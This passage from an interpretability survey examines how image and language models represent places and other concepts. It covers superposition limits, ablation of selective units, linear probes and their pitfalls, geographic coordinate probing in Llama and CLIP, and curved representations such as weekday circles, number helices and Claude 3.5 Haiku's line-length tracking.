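If two directions in d dimensions have coordinates chosen at random from +1/√d and −1/√d, their cosine is the sum of d products, each +1/d or −1/d at random. These mostly cancel, so the cosine's typical size is 1/√d, which is about 0.03 for d = 1,000 and about 0.02 for the 2,560 neurons in CLIP's layer. Large cosines are extremely rare, since the probability of one above μ in size is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). Counting all pairs then shows that at least e^(dμ²/4) directions can exist with every pairwise cosine below μ. For μ = 0.2, that is about 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions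 and about 130 billion in 2,560.

Because of interference, the number of concepts active at once is the tighter limit. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculated how many neurons a layer needs to store m concepts when at most k are active in any input. Each concept adds its own direction to the activation, and the readout must recover every concept's value to within a fixed error. If the readout can be nonlinear, a number of neurons proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. If each concept must be read out as a weighted sum of neuron activations, a number proportional to k² log m is enough, and at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are needed.

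The sufficient number of neurons grows with the logarithm of the total number of concepts, so squaring the total only doubles the number of neurons. But doubling the number of active concepts roughly quadruples the number of neurons needed for weighted sums, and only about doubles the number needed for nonlinear readouts. A layer could therefore store concepts as directions but have too few neurons for weighted sums to read them all.

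These bounds cover the worst case, in which all the interference pushes the same way, but usually much of it cancels. If ten other concepts are active at strength 1 in random directions, they disturb a reading in 2,560 dimensions by about √(10/2,560) ≈ 0.06. A shortage of neurons would therefore not prevent CLIP from representing San Francisco, though this doesn't show that CLIP stores the city in superposition.

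### Do selective units matter?

To test whether networks rely on their selective units, Morcos and colleagues removed units from three image classifiers and measured the damage. For handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was close to zero (0.095). For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no correlation. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading. But they measured selectivity for the classes the networks were trained to name, and left open whether the result holds for other features, such as textures or parts of objects.

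Within months, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They agreed that removing a unit barely affects overall accuracy, but they also measured accuracy on each class separately. In a network that sorts photos into 365 kinds of place, they removed a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. A 23-point loss in one of 365 equally common classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points, so it barely shows in the overall score. Researchers who remove units to find which ones a network needs to recognize San Francisco should therefore measure the loss on photos of San Francisco.

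Even so, most classes depended on a small group of units rather than a single one. Zhou and colleagues also removed units one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered that accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units had almost no effect.

Removing units from a trained network can't show whether it could have learned the task without selective units. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos added a penalty on class selectivity to the training loss. A network trained on CIFAR-10 lost no accuracy when its average selectivity was 2.5 times lower, and only about 2 percentage points when it was about 20 times lower. On a harder set of photos, reducing selectivity improved accuracy by more than 2 points. Even the most selective directions they could find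 became less selective, which suggests that the penalty hadn't just moved selectivity from single units to other directions. So a network can classify well with hardly any class-selective units outside its output layer, although networks trained in the usual way may still use the ones they have.

Later work suggests that the importance of class-selective units depends on the layer and the stage of training. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed a 50-layer classifier as it learned ImageNet. Class-selective units appeared in all layers in the first few epochs (passes through the training data), then became less common in the early and middle layers. Suppressing them from the start harmed the final accuracy, but suppressing them from the fifth epoch on made little difference. In the last group of layers, they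 stayed numerous, and throughout training, removing them did more damage than removing random units. CLIP's region neurons are also in a last layer, so this result suggests that they matter too, but the comparison is loose because CLIP learns from captions and has no fixed list of classes.

### Small groups of neurons in language models

Researchers have had the same argument about language models. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Wes Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes, each limited to reading k neurons. With k = 1, the probe finds the best single neuron for predicting a property. According to Feucht and Bau's summary, some neurons in the middle layers each stood for one property, such as text being Python code, while many in the early layers responded to several unrelated word sequences. A larger model may also divide a concept more finely than the investigator does. It might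 have separate neurons for acronyms, Python constants and shouting, where a small model has one neuron for all text in capitals. By the same logic, CLIP could have units for particular San Francisco scenes and none for the city.

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), Damai Dai and colleagues looked for neurons that store specific facts in the language model BERT. They had the model fill in blanks such as the capital of a country, estimated how much each neuron contributed to the right answer, and kept the few that scored highly across different wordings of the same fact. Suppressing these "knowledge neurons" lowered the probability of the right answer by roughly 30% on average, and amplifying them raised it by a similar amount. This is evidence that a few neurons influence a specific answer. But most of the probability remained after suppression, so the fact can't have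 been stored in those neurons alone.

Jingcheng Niu and colleagues challenged the interpretation in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024). They showed that the methods used to locate and edit facts also work on grammatical behavior, such as the choice between "this" and "these". They argue that the neurons hold patterns that favor certain words, which doesn't amount to knowing a fact. Hase and colleagues found that edits can succeed in layers where tracing shows little sign of the fact, which also casts doubt on the interpretation.

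More recent work has found small groups of neurons that control particular behaviors. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. In a task where the model must name the capital of the state that a given city is in, they found that small sets of neurons handled single steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and that changing their activations changed the answer. They also found that such computations can be described as compactly with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders, although Anthropic had found features easier to interpret than neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites a similar result for arithmetic, where small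 sets of neurons detect, for instance, whether a number falls in a certain range.

A comparable test for San Francisco would train a probe on one of CLIP's neurons, then ten, then a hundred, and measure its accuracy on new photos each time. If accuracy is poor with one neuron and good with ten, a small group of neurons represents the city, and a search for a single San Francisco neuron would miss it. If accuracy keeps rising past a hundred, the information is spread widely over the layer, and the probe should use every neuron in it.

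## Looking for a linear direction

When CLIP identifies a place correctly, a direction at its output separates that place from the alternatives. It is not known whether such a direction also exists in earlier layers, including the one OpenAI searched for a San Francisco neuron.

### What a correct answer guarantees

Let f be the list of numbers that summarizes a photo just before the image encoder's last step. In that step, CLIP multiplies f by a fixed table of weights P and rescales the result to length 1. The rescaling affects the scores of all captions equally, so the caption for San Francisco beats the caption for Los Angeles exactly when

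(t_SF − t_LA) · (P f) > 0

where t_SF and t_LA are the captions' embeddings. This tests the photo along a single direction of the embedding. Because P is a fixed table, it also tests a single direction of f, so the guarantee reaches back one step. It doesn't reach the layer OpenAI searched. The attention step after that layer mixes the parts of a photo in proportions that depend on the photo, so a correct answer implies no fixed direction there.

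Even at the output, CLIP's ability to name a city correctly doesn't guarantee that the city has its own direction. Suppose a San Francisco photo scores 0.24 with the San Francisco caption and 0.22 with the Los Angeles caption, while a Los Angeles photo scores 0.26 and 0.29, respectively. CLIP names both correctly, but the Los Angeles photo has the higher San Francisco score, so no minimum score on that caption alone would accept only the San Francisco photo. The difference between the two caption embeddings does separate the photos, but it is a direction for telling the two cities apart. To pick one neighborhood out of ten, CLIP has to score the correct caption above each of the other nine.

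The captions also don't supply the best directions. Radford and colleagues found that, on average over 20 datasets, the captions did as well as a linear classifier trained on four labeled images per class. Matching them took from less than one image per class to 184, depending on the dataset. Most classifiers trained on all the training data scored 10 to 25 percentage points higher than the captions. CLIP can therefore fail to name a place even when its embedding contains a good direction for it.

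### Fitting a direction to examples

To look for a direction in an earlier layer, an investigator records the layer's activations for photos labeled as San Francisco or elsewhere, then fits a linear probe. The probe multiplies each neuron's activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability that the photo shows San Francisco. Logistic regression, the usual fitting method, adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The weights define the direction, and the investigator tests how well it separates the two groups in new photos.

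A simpler method takes the average activation for San Francisco photos and subtracts the average for all others. This difference of means can point in a different direction from the probe. Suppose a layer has two neurons, San Francisco adds (1, 0) to the activation, and fog adds (f, f), where f varies widely between photos and is unrelated to the city. The difference of means is (1, 0), which is what the city contributes. But projecting activations onto it gives 1 + f for San Francisco and f for elsewhere, so a foggy photo from elsewhere can score higher than a clear one from San Francisco. Logistic regression would find weights proportional to (1, −1), which cancel the fog and give 1 for San Francisco and 0 for elsewhere. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that a fitted probe can separate two groups better than the difference of means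 when something other than their averages best distinguishes them.

The ranking of the directions can reverse when the aim is to change what the network does. Adding (1, 0) to the activation of a photo from elsewhere produces the activation of a San Francisco photo with the same fog, whereas adding (1, −1) produces an activation that no photo in the example has. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found a similar pattern for true and false statements in language models. Probes based on the difference of means classified statements about as accurately as other probes, but their directions had more influence on the models' outputs.

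A probe with thousands of weights can also read a property from directions that the network doesn't use. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain why. They describe the activations with perpendicular directions along which the data vary independently, and give the best weight for each direction when the probe predicts a number:

weight = c / (v + λ/n)

Here v is the variance of the activations along the direction, c is their covariance with the property, n is the number of examples, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. Linear regression with this penalty is called ridge regression.

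Suppose a direction the network uses has v = 1 and c = 0.5, and an almost silent one has v = 0.0001 and c = 0.001. Without a penalty, the probe gives them weights of 0.5 and 10, so it points almost entirely along the silent direction. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become about 0.45 and 0.01.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on the language model Llama-2-7B with people's birth years. They replaced the activation's component along a probe's direction with another person's value, then checked whether the predicted decade moved toward that person's. The probe trained without a penalty predicted birth years in its training data more accurately than the penalized probe, but swapping along its direction left the error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. With the penalty that worked best, the error fell to 7.1, close to the 6.4 they reached with a direction chosen for its effect on the output.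 They therefore recommend choosing the penalty by how well the intervention works instead of by prediction accuracy.

A high score may also reflect what the probe has memorized. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by comparing a real task with a meaningless control. The real task was to label words in sentences by part of speech, using the activations of the language model ELMo. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in all sentences. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so it could memorize a great deal. A nonlinear probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still defines a probe's selectivity as the gap between these two accuracies, which differs from the selectivity of a neuron. *Information-Theoretic Probing for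 Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control may be too unlike real language for a fair comparison, since the best strategy for it is pure memorization.

For photos, the equivalent control assigns each street a random city and gives all its photos that label. A probe can learn these labels only by recognizing streets, so its best possible score is the share of test photos from streets in the training set, plus lucky guesses on the rest. Keeping every street out of one set or the other rules out this kind of memorization, because the probe can then only score at chance on the control.

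### Coordinates in language models

Researchers can also train a probe to predict a place's coordinates instead of its name. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) did this for the Llama-2 language models in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They fed the models 39,585 place names from around the world, 29,997 from the United States and 19,838 from New York City. At each layer, they recorded the activation at the last token of each name and fitted a ridge regression to predict latitude and longitude from it.

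Each probe's score is R², which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the true values. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The table gives R² on new places for the largest model, 60% of the way through its layers. It also gives an error measure for whole areas (countries, states or boroughs), first with them included in the probe's training data and then with them left out. For each place, this error is the share of other places whose predicted locations are closer to its true location than its own predicted location is. Random guessing scores 0.5.

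| Places | R² | Error, area included | Error, area left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |

Nonlinear probes scored only slightly higher than linear ones on the world and the United States, and lower on New York, so Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models represent coordinates linearly, or at least in a form that a weighted sum can read. They expected the weak New York result because most of the places were obscure. The largest model also improved most over the smaller ones on New York, which they took as a hint that even larger models could form detailed maps of cities.

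They raise a serious objection to their own result. A model might have a direction for each country but none for latitude. A probe could then weight each country's direction by that country's average latitude and place every town at the center of its country. The map would come from the probe's training labels. If latitudes have a standard deviation of 25° worldwide and 5° within a typical country, a probe on a model that represents only countries would still reach R² = 1 − (5/25)² = 0.96.

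The last column of the table tests this. If the model knew only separate countries, a probe trained without a country would have no basis for placing its towns. Leaving a country out more than doubled the error for the world, but the error stayed far below 0.5. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction from the others, though not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the models have learned geography themselves, and they note that a hierarchy of larger regions could produce the same pattern. For New York, the error with a borough left out was 0.433, not far from chance. Placing the San Francisco neighborhoods is also a city-scale problem, and at that scale the evidence for a coordinate direction is poor.

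Later studies extended the method to other language models. De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025) review these studies in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* and conclude that linear probes have recovered broad continental and national patterns but can capture only a limited range of geographical relationships.

### Coordinates in image models

In *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of probe to networks that process photos, including CLIP. They sorted Flickr photos into 40 groups by content, such as streets, food and signs, and added a collection of landmarks. They took 5,000 images from each of these sets, with at most five from any one area, and fitted a ridge regression to predict latitude and longitude from each layer's summary of an image.

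For a large CLIP model, R² was 0.77 on streets, 0.72 on landmarks and 0.16 on close-ups of objects. The highest score, 0.88, came from a Qwen2.5 vision-language model on landmarks when prompted for the coordinates. Without a prompt, the two Qwen models reached 0.74 and 0.75. The activation in the prompted test comes from just before the model writes its answer, so some of the gain may come from a coordinate estimate that the model forms only when asked. In Gemma 3, R² fell in the later layers without a prompt, sometimes below zero, but stayed higher with a prompt.

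Models trained on images with captions scored higher than models trained on images alone. The best comparison is between models trained on the same image collection. On landmarks, a captioned model with 300 million weights scored 0.70, while an image-only model of the same size scored 0.26 and one with 7 billion weights scored 0.56. The models also differed in the number of training steps, but the captioned models' lead is consistent with CLIP having learned places largely because captions name them. Exact memorization of the test photos' captions is a less likely explanation, because no score fell by more than 0.025 when Locatelli and colleagues removed photos whose captions mentioned a country or coordinates.

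If CLIP had a single latitude direction, probes trained on different kinds of photo should all find it. The latitude weights of such probes had an average correlation of 0.55 in the large CLIP model and 0.29 in the largest DINOv2 model, which learned from images alone. The correlations for longitude were similar. CLIP's probes thus agree in part, though some of the disagreement could come from noise in the fitting.

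Locatelli and colleagues then asked how many of the activation's numbers a probe needs. They ranked the numbers by the size of their weights in the full probe, then refitted the probe using only the top ones. About 40% of the numbers were enough for nearly the best score in every model tested, and in the Qwen models the top 10% gave 90% of the best score. They conclude that geographic information is concentrated in a compact subset, but 40% is a large share to call compact, about 307 of CLIP's 768 numbers. They also report no comparison with a random 40%, which could do nearly as well if many numbers carry overlapping information. The count also doesn't determine whether a direction exists, because a direction can give weight to all 768 numbers or to only one.

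Researchers tested whether these numbers affect the output of the smaller Qwen model. They took the half of the activation's numbers ranked most important for location from a photo of the Trevi Fountain and put them into the activation for a photo of the Step Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt. The model then described the picture as the Step Pyramid in Rome, Italy.

This is the study's most striking result, but such swaps rarely worked. One made the model place Cologne Cathedral in Paris, but a similar one failed to make it place the Eiffel Tower in Cologne. Another produced a "Hagou Basil Mosque" in "Istanbul, Italy". The table gives results for 208 pairs of landmarks, first for the ranked swap and then for a swap of equally many random numbers.

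| Share swapped | Location changed as intended | Landmark's name kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% / 0% | 73% / 76% | 1% / 0% |
| 50% | 12% / 2% | 33% / 41% | 2% / 1% |
| 60% | 78% / 41% | 12% / 20% | 11% / 6% |
| 70% | 93% / 83% | 5% / 10% | 4% / 7% |

At best, the swap changed the landmark's location and kept its name in 11% of cases (about 23 pairs), compared with 6% (about 12 pairs) for random swaps of the same size. These rates are lower bounds, because the scoring required exact spelling and counted slightly garbled text as failure. When the researchers swapped 60% of the numbers, the ranked ones changed the location in 78% of cases and random ones in 41%, so the ranked numbers seem to carry more of the location. But they also carry much of the landmark's identity. The experiment doesn't test the probe's direction either, because it replaces whole numbers in the activation,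 along with everything else they encode. The swap that Emneby and colleagues used for birth years would be a closer test, because it changes only the component along one direction.

### From R² to kilometers

An R² of 0.88 sounds close to perfect, but the remaining error is large on a map. If true latitudes have a standard deviation of 25°, the typical error is

25° × √(1 − 0.88) ≈ 8.7°

One degree of latitude is about 111 km, so this is about 960 km, more than the distance from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The next table repeats the calculation for higher scores. Its last column shows how many bits of information the probe gives about latitude, assuming bell-shaped distributions.

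| R² | Typical latitude error | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 960 km | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 280 km | 3.3 |
| 0.9999 | 28 km | 6.6 |
| 0.99999987 | 1 km | 11.4 |

A probe would need an R² within about 10⁻⁷ of 1 to reach an error of 1 km. A probe with an R² of 0.88 supplies about 3 bits of information about location, even if longitude adds as much as latitude, while picking one neighborhood-sized area from all the world's land takes about 26 bits.

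Measured errors are of the same order of magnitude. Locatelli and colleagues report median errors between 963 and 1,174 km on landmarks for five models. CLIP's median error was 828 km in Europe and 8,152 km in South America, which had far fewer photos in the collection. Longitude poses an extra problem because it jumps from 180° to −180° in the middle of the Pacific. A forum post, *There is a globe in your LLM*, avoids the jump by predicting positions in three-dimensional space from the activations of Llama-3-8B. Its average error was 535 miles (about 860 km), measured in a straight line through the Earth.

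R² values from areas of different sizes are hard to compare. Gurnee and Tegmark's 0.911 for the world corresponds to a latitude error of about 830 km, again assuming a spread of 25°. If places in New York have a north-south spread of 8 km, their 0.359 for the city corresponds to an error of 6.4 km. The New York error is far smaller, but all the places are in the city, so guessing its center each time would already give an error of 8 km. The activations reduce that error by only a fifth.

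The activations may still contain street-level information. The lookup of similar reference images, for example, placed 13.9% of test photos within 1 km. Predicting location with a coordinate probe is harder, because the probe must fit the whole world with one weighted sum for latitude and one for longitude.

Even perfect directions for latitude and longitude would not supply a direction for San Francisco. The city lies in the interior of the inhabited world on the plane those two directions span, so any straight line with San Francisco on one side also has many other places on that side. Singling out the city requires several thresholds or another direction that responds specifically to San Francisco. An investigator has to train a probe on place names to look for that direction.

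### Eight areas of Los Angeles

Lee and colleagues trained such a probe on eight areas of Greater Los Angeles, including Hollywood, Koreatown, Santa Monica and Long Beach, using 9,085 street-view images. They compared CLIP's answers from captions with the results of two kinds of training, one that leaves the image encoder unchanged ("frozen") and one that adapts it.

| Method | Image encoder | Accuracy |
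|---|---|---|
| Captions, no training | frozen | 39.03% |
| Captions, with trained scale and offsets | frozen | 41.45% |
| Linear classifier on image features | frozen | 38.52% |
| Last block retrained, with a classifier | adapted | 75.94% |
| Small added weights in many layers (LoRA) | adapted | 78.36% |
| Whole encoder retrained | adapted | 82.10% |

The results seem to show that CLIP's features contain little linear information about the areas and that the encoder has to learn to distinguish them, but several details of the experiment make that conclusion uncertain.

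The fair baseline for the 39% is the largest area's share of the test images, rather than the 12.5% expected from random guessing. Lee and colleagues sampled the same number of images per square kilometer from each area, so larger areas contributed more images, and a model that always named the largest area would score above 12.5%.

Some results would fit a model that gives the same few answers regardless of the picture. Scrambling the images in blocks of 16 by 16 pixels changed only 11–15% of the frozen methods' answers, although it cut CLIP's accuracy on a test of everyday objects from 89.7% to 33.9%. However, reducing the images to outlines lowered accuracy from captions to 21.5%, so the answers probably depend partly on the picture.

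The linear classifier may also have had too little training, or the wrong kind. The caption method with trained scale and offsets is also a linear classifier. If both methods read the same rescaled features, the general linear classifier could have learned the same solution, but it scored three points lower, a difference of 40 test images. Chance could explain part of this, since the study used a single random seed and 1,363 test images. Still, the classifier had an average of almost 800 training images per area and scored no higher than captions that had used none. It did learn something, because its wrong answers were closer on average. The mean distance from an image to the center of the predicted area fell from 12.3 to 11.2 km.

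Other linear classifiers on CLIP features have gained much more from training. On Country211, Radford and colleagues' classifier beat the captions by ten points. They fitted each classifier close to its optimum and tried a wide range of penalties on large weights. In *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues solved a similar problem to its optimum on a smaller CLIP model, treating the class names as additional training examples. Average accuracy over 11 datasets rose from 65.3% with captions alone to 81.4% with 16 images per class. None of those datasets involves identifying where a photo was taken, so the comparison can't prove that the Los Angeles classifier was poorly fitted. But Lee and colleagues trained theirs for ten passes through the data with a single starting learning rate, and they list stronger probes on frozen features as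 future work.

A third problem with the high scores is that the researchers split the data by image, not by location, and each location has up to four images facing different ways. So 55% of the test images share their coordinates with a training image, and 80% lie within 50 m of one. A model that memorized the area of every training location, recognized any view within 50 m of one, and guessed at random elsewhere would score 0.797 + 0.203/8 ≈ 82%, almost exactly the fully retrained encoder's result. This doesn't show that the encoder worked this way, but Lee and colleagues say they can't exclude memorized locations, so its score is not evidence of a general ability to tell Hollywood from Koreatown on an unfamiliar street. The frozen linear classifier could have benefited from the same overlap but didn't.

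The study therefore supports only the claim that one linear classifier, trained in one way on the final features, separated the areas no better than captions did.

The other results support the warning by Lee and colleagues that a weak readout doesn't prove the information is missing. In the run that scored 75.94%, they retrained only the encoder's last block and the classifier after it. The earlier layers stayed as OpenCLIP had trained them, so whatever the retrained block used to tell the areas apart was already in its input. The block acted as a large nonlinear probe that could combine information from all patches of the image, while the linear classifier received only the final summary. Part of the score may come from memorized locations, as with the other adapted models. But the unmodified layers evidently passed on enough information to identify the areas of most test images, in a form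 that the original last block and a weighted sum did not extract.

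## Looking for curved structures

In the Los Angeles experiment, a retrained last block could distinguish areas that a weighted sum of the final features could not. One possible reason is that a layer arranges places along a curved line or surface, in which case a probe for a single direction may recover their positions only approximately.

### Why a network would bend a representation

Suppose a layer places three neighborhoods on a straight line, at −1, 0 and 1. A weighted sum and one threshold can select either end but not the middle alone, because the sum at the middle is the average of the sums at the two ends. If the layer instead places them on an arc, at (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), the second coordinate is 1 for the middle neighborhood and 0 for the other two, so a threshold of 0.5 on that coordinate isolates the middle one.

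The margin shrinks as the number of places grows. If N points lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the best direction for picking out a point runs from the center through that point. Along this direction the point itself scores 1 and its two neighbors score cos(2π/N), which leaves a gap of

1 − cos(2π/N)

The gap is 0.29 for 8 points but only 0.002 for 100. Each of the 100 points still has its own direction, though very little noise makes that direction useless.

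Extra dimensions widen the gap. Suppose we give each of the 100 points two more coordinates, which run around a second circle ten times as fast, and shrink everything so that the points keep length 1. The smallest gap is then 0.095, about 48 times larger. Points ten steps apart coincide on the fast circle, but the slow circle separates them. Engineers use the same method to encode map coordinates. *CartoVec* (2026) describes an encoder that first converts a position into sines and cosines at 20 frequencies. The low-frequency values change gradually across the map, and the high-frequency values separate places that are close together.

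A curve that winds through more dimensions also allows the next layer to compute more, because layers rely heavily on weighted sums of their inputs. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, point out that a weighted sum can recover a value z from a simple arc, but not much else. If the activation also has coordinates proportional to z² and z³, a weighted sum can produce any cubic function of z, including one that peaks in the middle of the range.

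### Circles for weekdays and months

Two unrelated directions also span a plane, so an investigator who finds a two-dimensional pattern needs a rule for deciding whether it is one feature or two. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) give such a rule in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They use "feature" for any property of the input that the activations encode as a list of numbers. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active at the same time, and irreducible otherwise.

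Engels and colleagues give the latitude and longitude of place names as an example of independent parts, and a set of dog breeds, each with its own direction, as an example of parts that never occur together. A circle of weekdays fits neither description. On a circle, one coordinate narrows the other down to at most two values, however you rotate the axes, so the coordinates are never independent. There is also no direction along which most of the days have a value of zero. Real activations meet such conditions only roughly, so Engels and colleagues score how reducible a feature is instead of giving a yes or no.

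Engels and colleagues grouped similar entries in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders and found circles for weekdays, months and twentieth-century years in GPT-2, and for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B. The GPT-2 circles ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, for irreducibility among 1,000 groups. The researchers don't know why they found so few other interpretable shapes.

To test whether models use the circles, researchers asked them questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. The researchers then fitted a plane in which the activations for the different starting days form a circle. They moved an activation to the point for another day and set its components outside the plane to their averages. In early layers, this shifted the model's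 answer toward the correct answer for the new day almost as strongly as replacing the layer's whole activation at the starting day's token.

They also moved the activation to points that no real weekday occupies, at many angles and distances from the center. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. The phrase "very early on" moved a weekday's activation toward the previous day and "very late on" moved it toward the next, so the positions between the days also have meaning. GPT-2 has clear circles but got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, so the shape alone is no evidence that a model can use it for arithmetic.

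### A helix for addition

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more elaborate shape for the numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They model the activation for a number a as a weighted combination of

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The paper calls this combination of one straight line and four circles, nine terms in all, a generalized helix. The circle with T = 10 encodes the last digit, so 7, 17 and 27 fall at the same point on it. The circle with T = 2 separates even numbers from odd ones.

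In the main test, they gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activation with the fitted helix for the right number, and measured how much this raised the model's score for the correct answer. The table compares the helix with the actual activation, with its nine principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) and with a nine-term polynomial.

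| Replacement | a + b | a − 23 | a ÷ 5, rounded down | a × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 8.34 | 7.45 | 5.48 | 7.86 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 7.05 | 4.55 | 5.16 |
| Principal components | 6.13 | 6.16 | 5.24 | 6.65 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 | 2.93 | 4.55 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the real activation and did better than the principal components. It did worse than the principal components for multiplication and division, so the representation of numbers must have structure that the helix leaves out. Removing the helix from the activation hurt addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

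Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, the way a clock hand at 3 moves to 7 when it advances four hours. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy both helices to the last token, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Rotation would require computing an expression such as cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that does this. Replacing activations with the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama than in the other two models.

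Results from individual neurons are compatible with the helices. GPT-J could solve 80% of the problems using only 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, with the rest held at their averages. The inputs to these neurons rise and fall periodically with a, b and a + b. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs with values calculated from the helices, the model kept roughly three quarters of its performance. The same skill can therefore appear as a few thousand neurons or as one shape that they all take as input.

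### How Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps count of a line

The most detailed study of a curved code, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), investigated how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks when continuing text wrapped at a fixed width. The model receives tokens without their lengths, so it has to work out how many characters the line already contains, how wide the lines are and how long the next word is. In the main example, lines hold at most 50 characters and the current one has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs 10 more with its space and period, so the model should start a new line.

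The researchers first tried probes for single directions and made little progress, partly because they did not yet know which quantities the model tracks. Even so, a linear probe after layer 1 predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, or a typical error of about 5 characters if counts are spread evenly from 1 to 150. An investigator could have stopped there and reported a single direction for the count.

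However, when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150, the averages traced a twisting curve instead of lying along that direction. Capturing 95% of their variance took six dimensions, whereas a straight line would need one. Neighboring counts have similar activations, counts further apart have partly opposite ones, and counts further apart still are similar again. The same pattern appeared in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, in which each point attracted its nearest neighbors in the sequence and repelled the rest. The pattern seems to be a by-product of fitting many distinguishable values into a few dimensions.

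A straight line would be a poor way for the model to represent counts. If the counts were evenly spaced along it, the activation for 150 would have to be far longer than the one for 1, but the network's normalization steps rescale activations to similar lengths. On a curve, the activations for all the counts can have similar lengths and still be far enough apart to distinguish.

Two interventions tested whether the model uses the curve. Removing the subspace that contains the curve from one early layer substantially hurt predictions only where the next token was a line break. The second intervention changed the count in the "aluminum" example by subtracting the average activation for the true count and adding the average for another count. The researchers made this change on the last two tokens, in three adjacent early layers. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change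 whether the model broke the line.

#### Comparing the count with the width

The model stores the line width along a second curve, on the tokens that end earlier lines. An attention head then compares the two curves by multiplying the current token's activation by one weight matrix and an earlier token's activation by another. The better the results match, the more information the head takes from the earlier token.

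A circle shows the principle. Place the count i at the angle iα and the width w at the angle wα. The match between them is cos((w − i)α), which is highest when the line is exactly full. If the head first rotates the count by a further angle εα, the match becomes

cos((w − i − ε)α)

and peaks when ε characters remain. The same rotation works for every line width. If the model stored both quantities as plain numbers on a line, the head could only multiply them, and the product i · w has no peak near the end of a line.

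One attention head can't represent the number of remaining characters precisely enough, because its output is similar at 5 and at 17. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and their outputs change fastest over different ranges of remaining characters. Each head's outputs lie nearly on a line, but the sum of three heads' outputs traces a curve in two dimensions, with the possible values evenly spaced along it.

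Near the end of the network, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word vary along almost perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, such a boundary ranked a position that needed a line break above one that didn't 91% of the time.

#### Building the curve from several heads

It takes several heads to produce the character count. Five heads in the first layer each write almost along a straight line, and the curve appears only when their outputs are added. Together, these five predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

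Each of these heads attends to the previous line break for a certain number of tokens and then spreads its attention over recent tokens. This pattern gives a rough token count. The head's weights convert that count into characters, at about four per token, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Someone who examined only one head would find a crude signal about line position and could easily miss the precise count.

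Gurnee and colleagues used this account to predict a mistake by the model. Some of the heads also attend to the string "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list code changes. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the line's length, these heads attended to it and the model stopped predicting the line break correctly. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and most of the few that were disruptive were related to code or delimiters.

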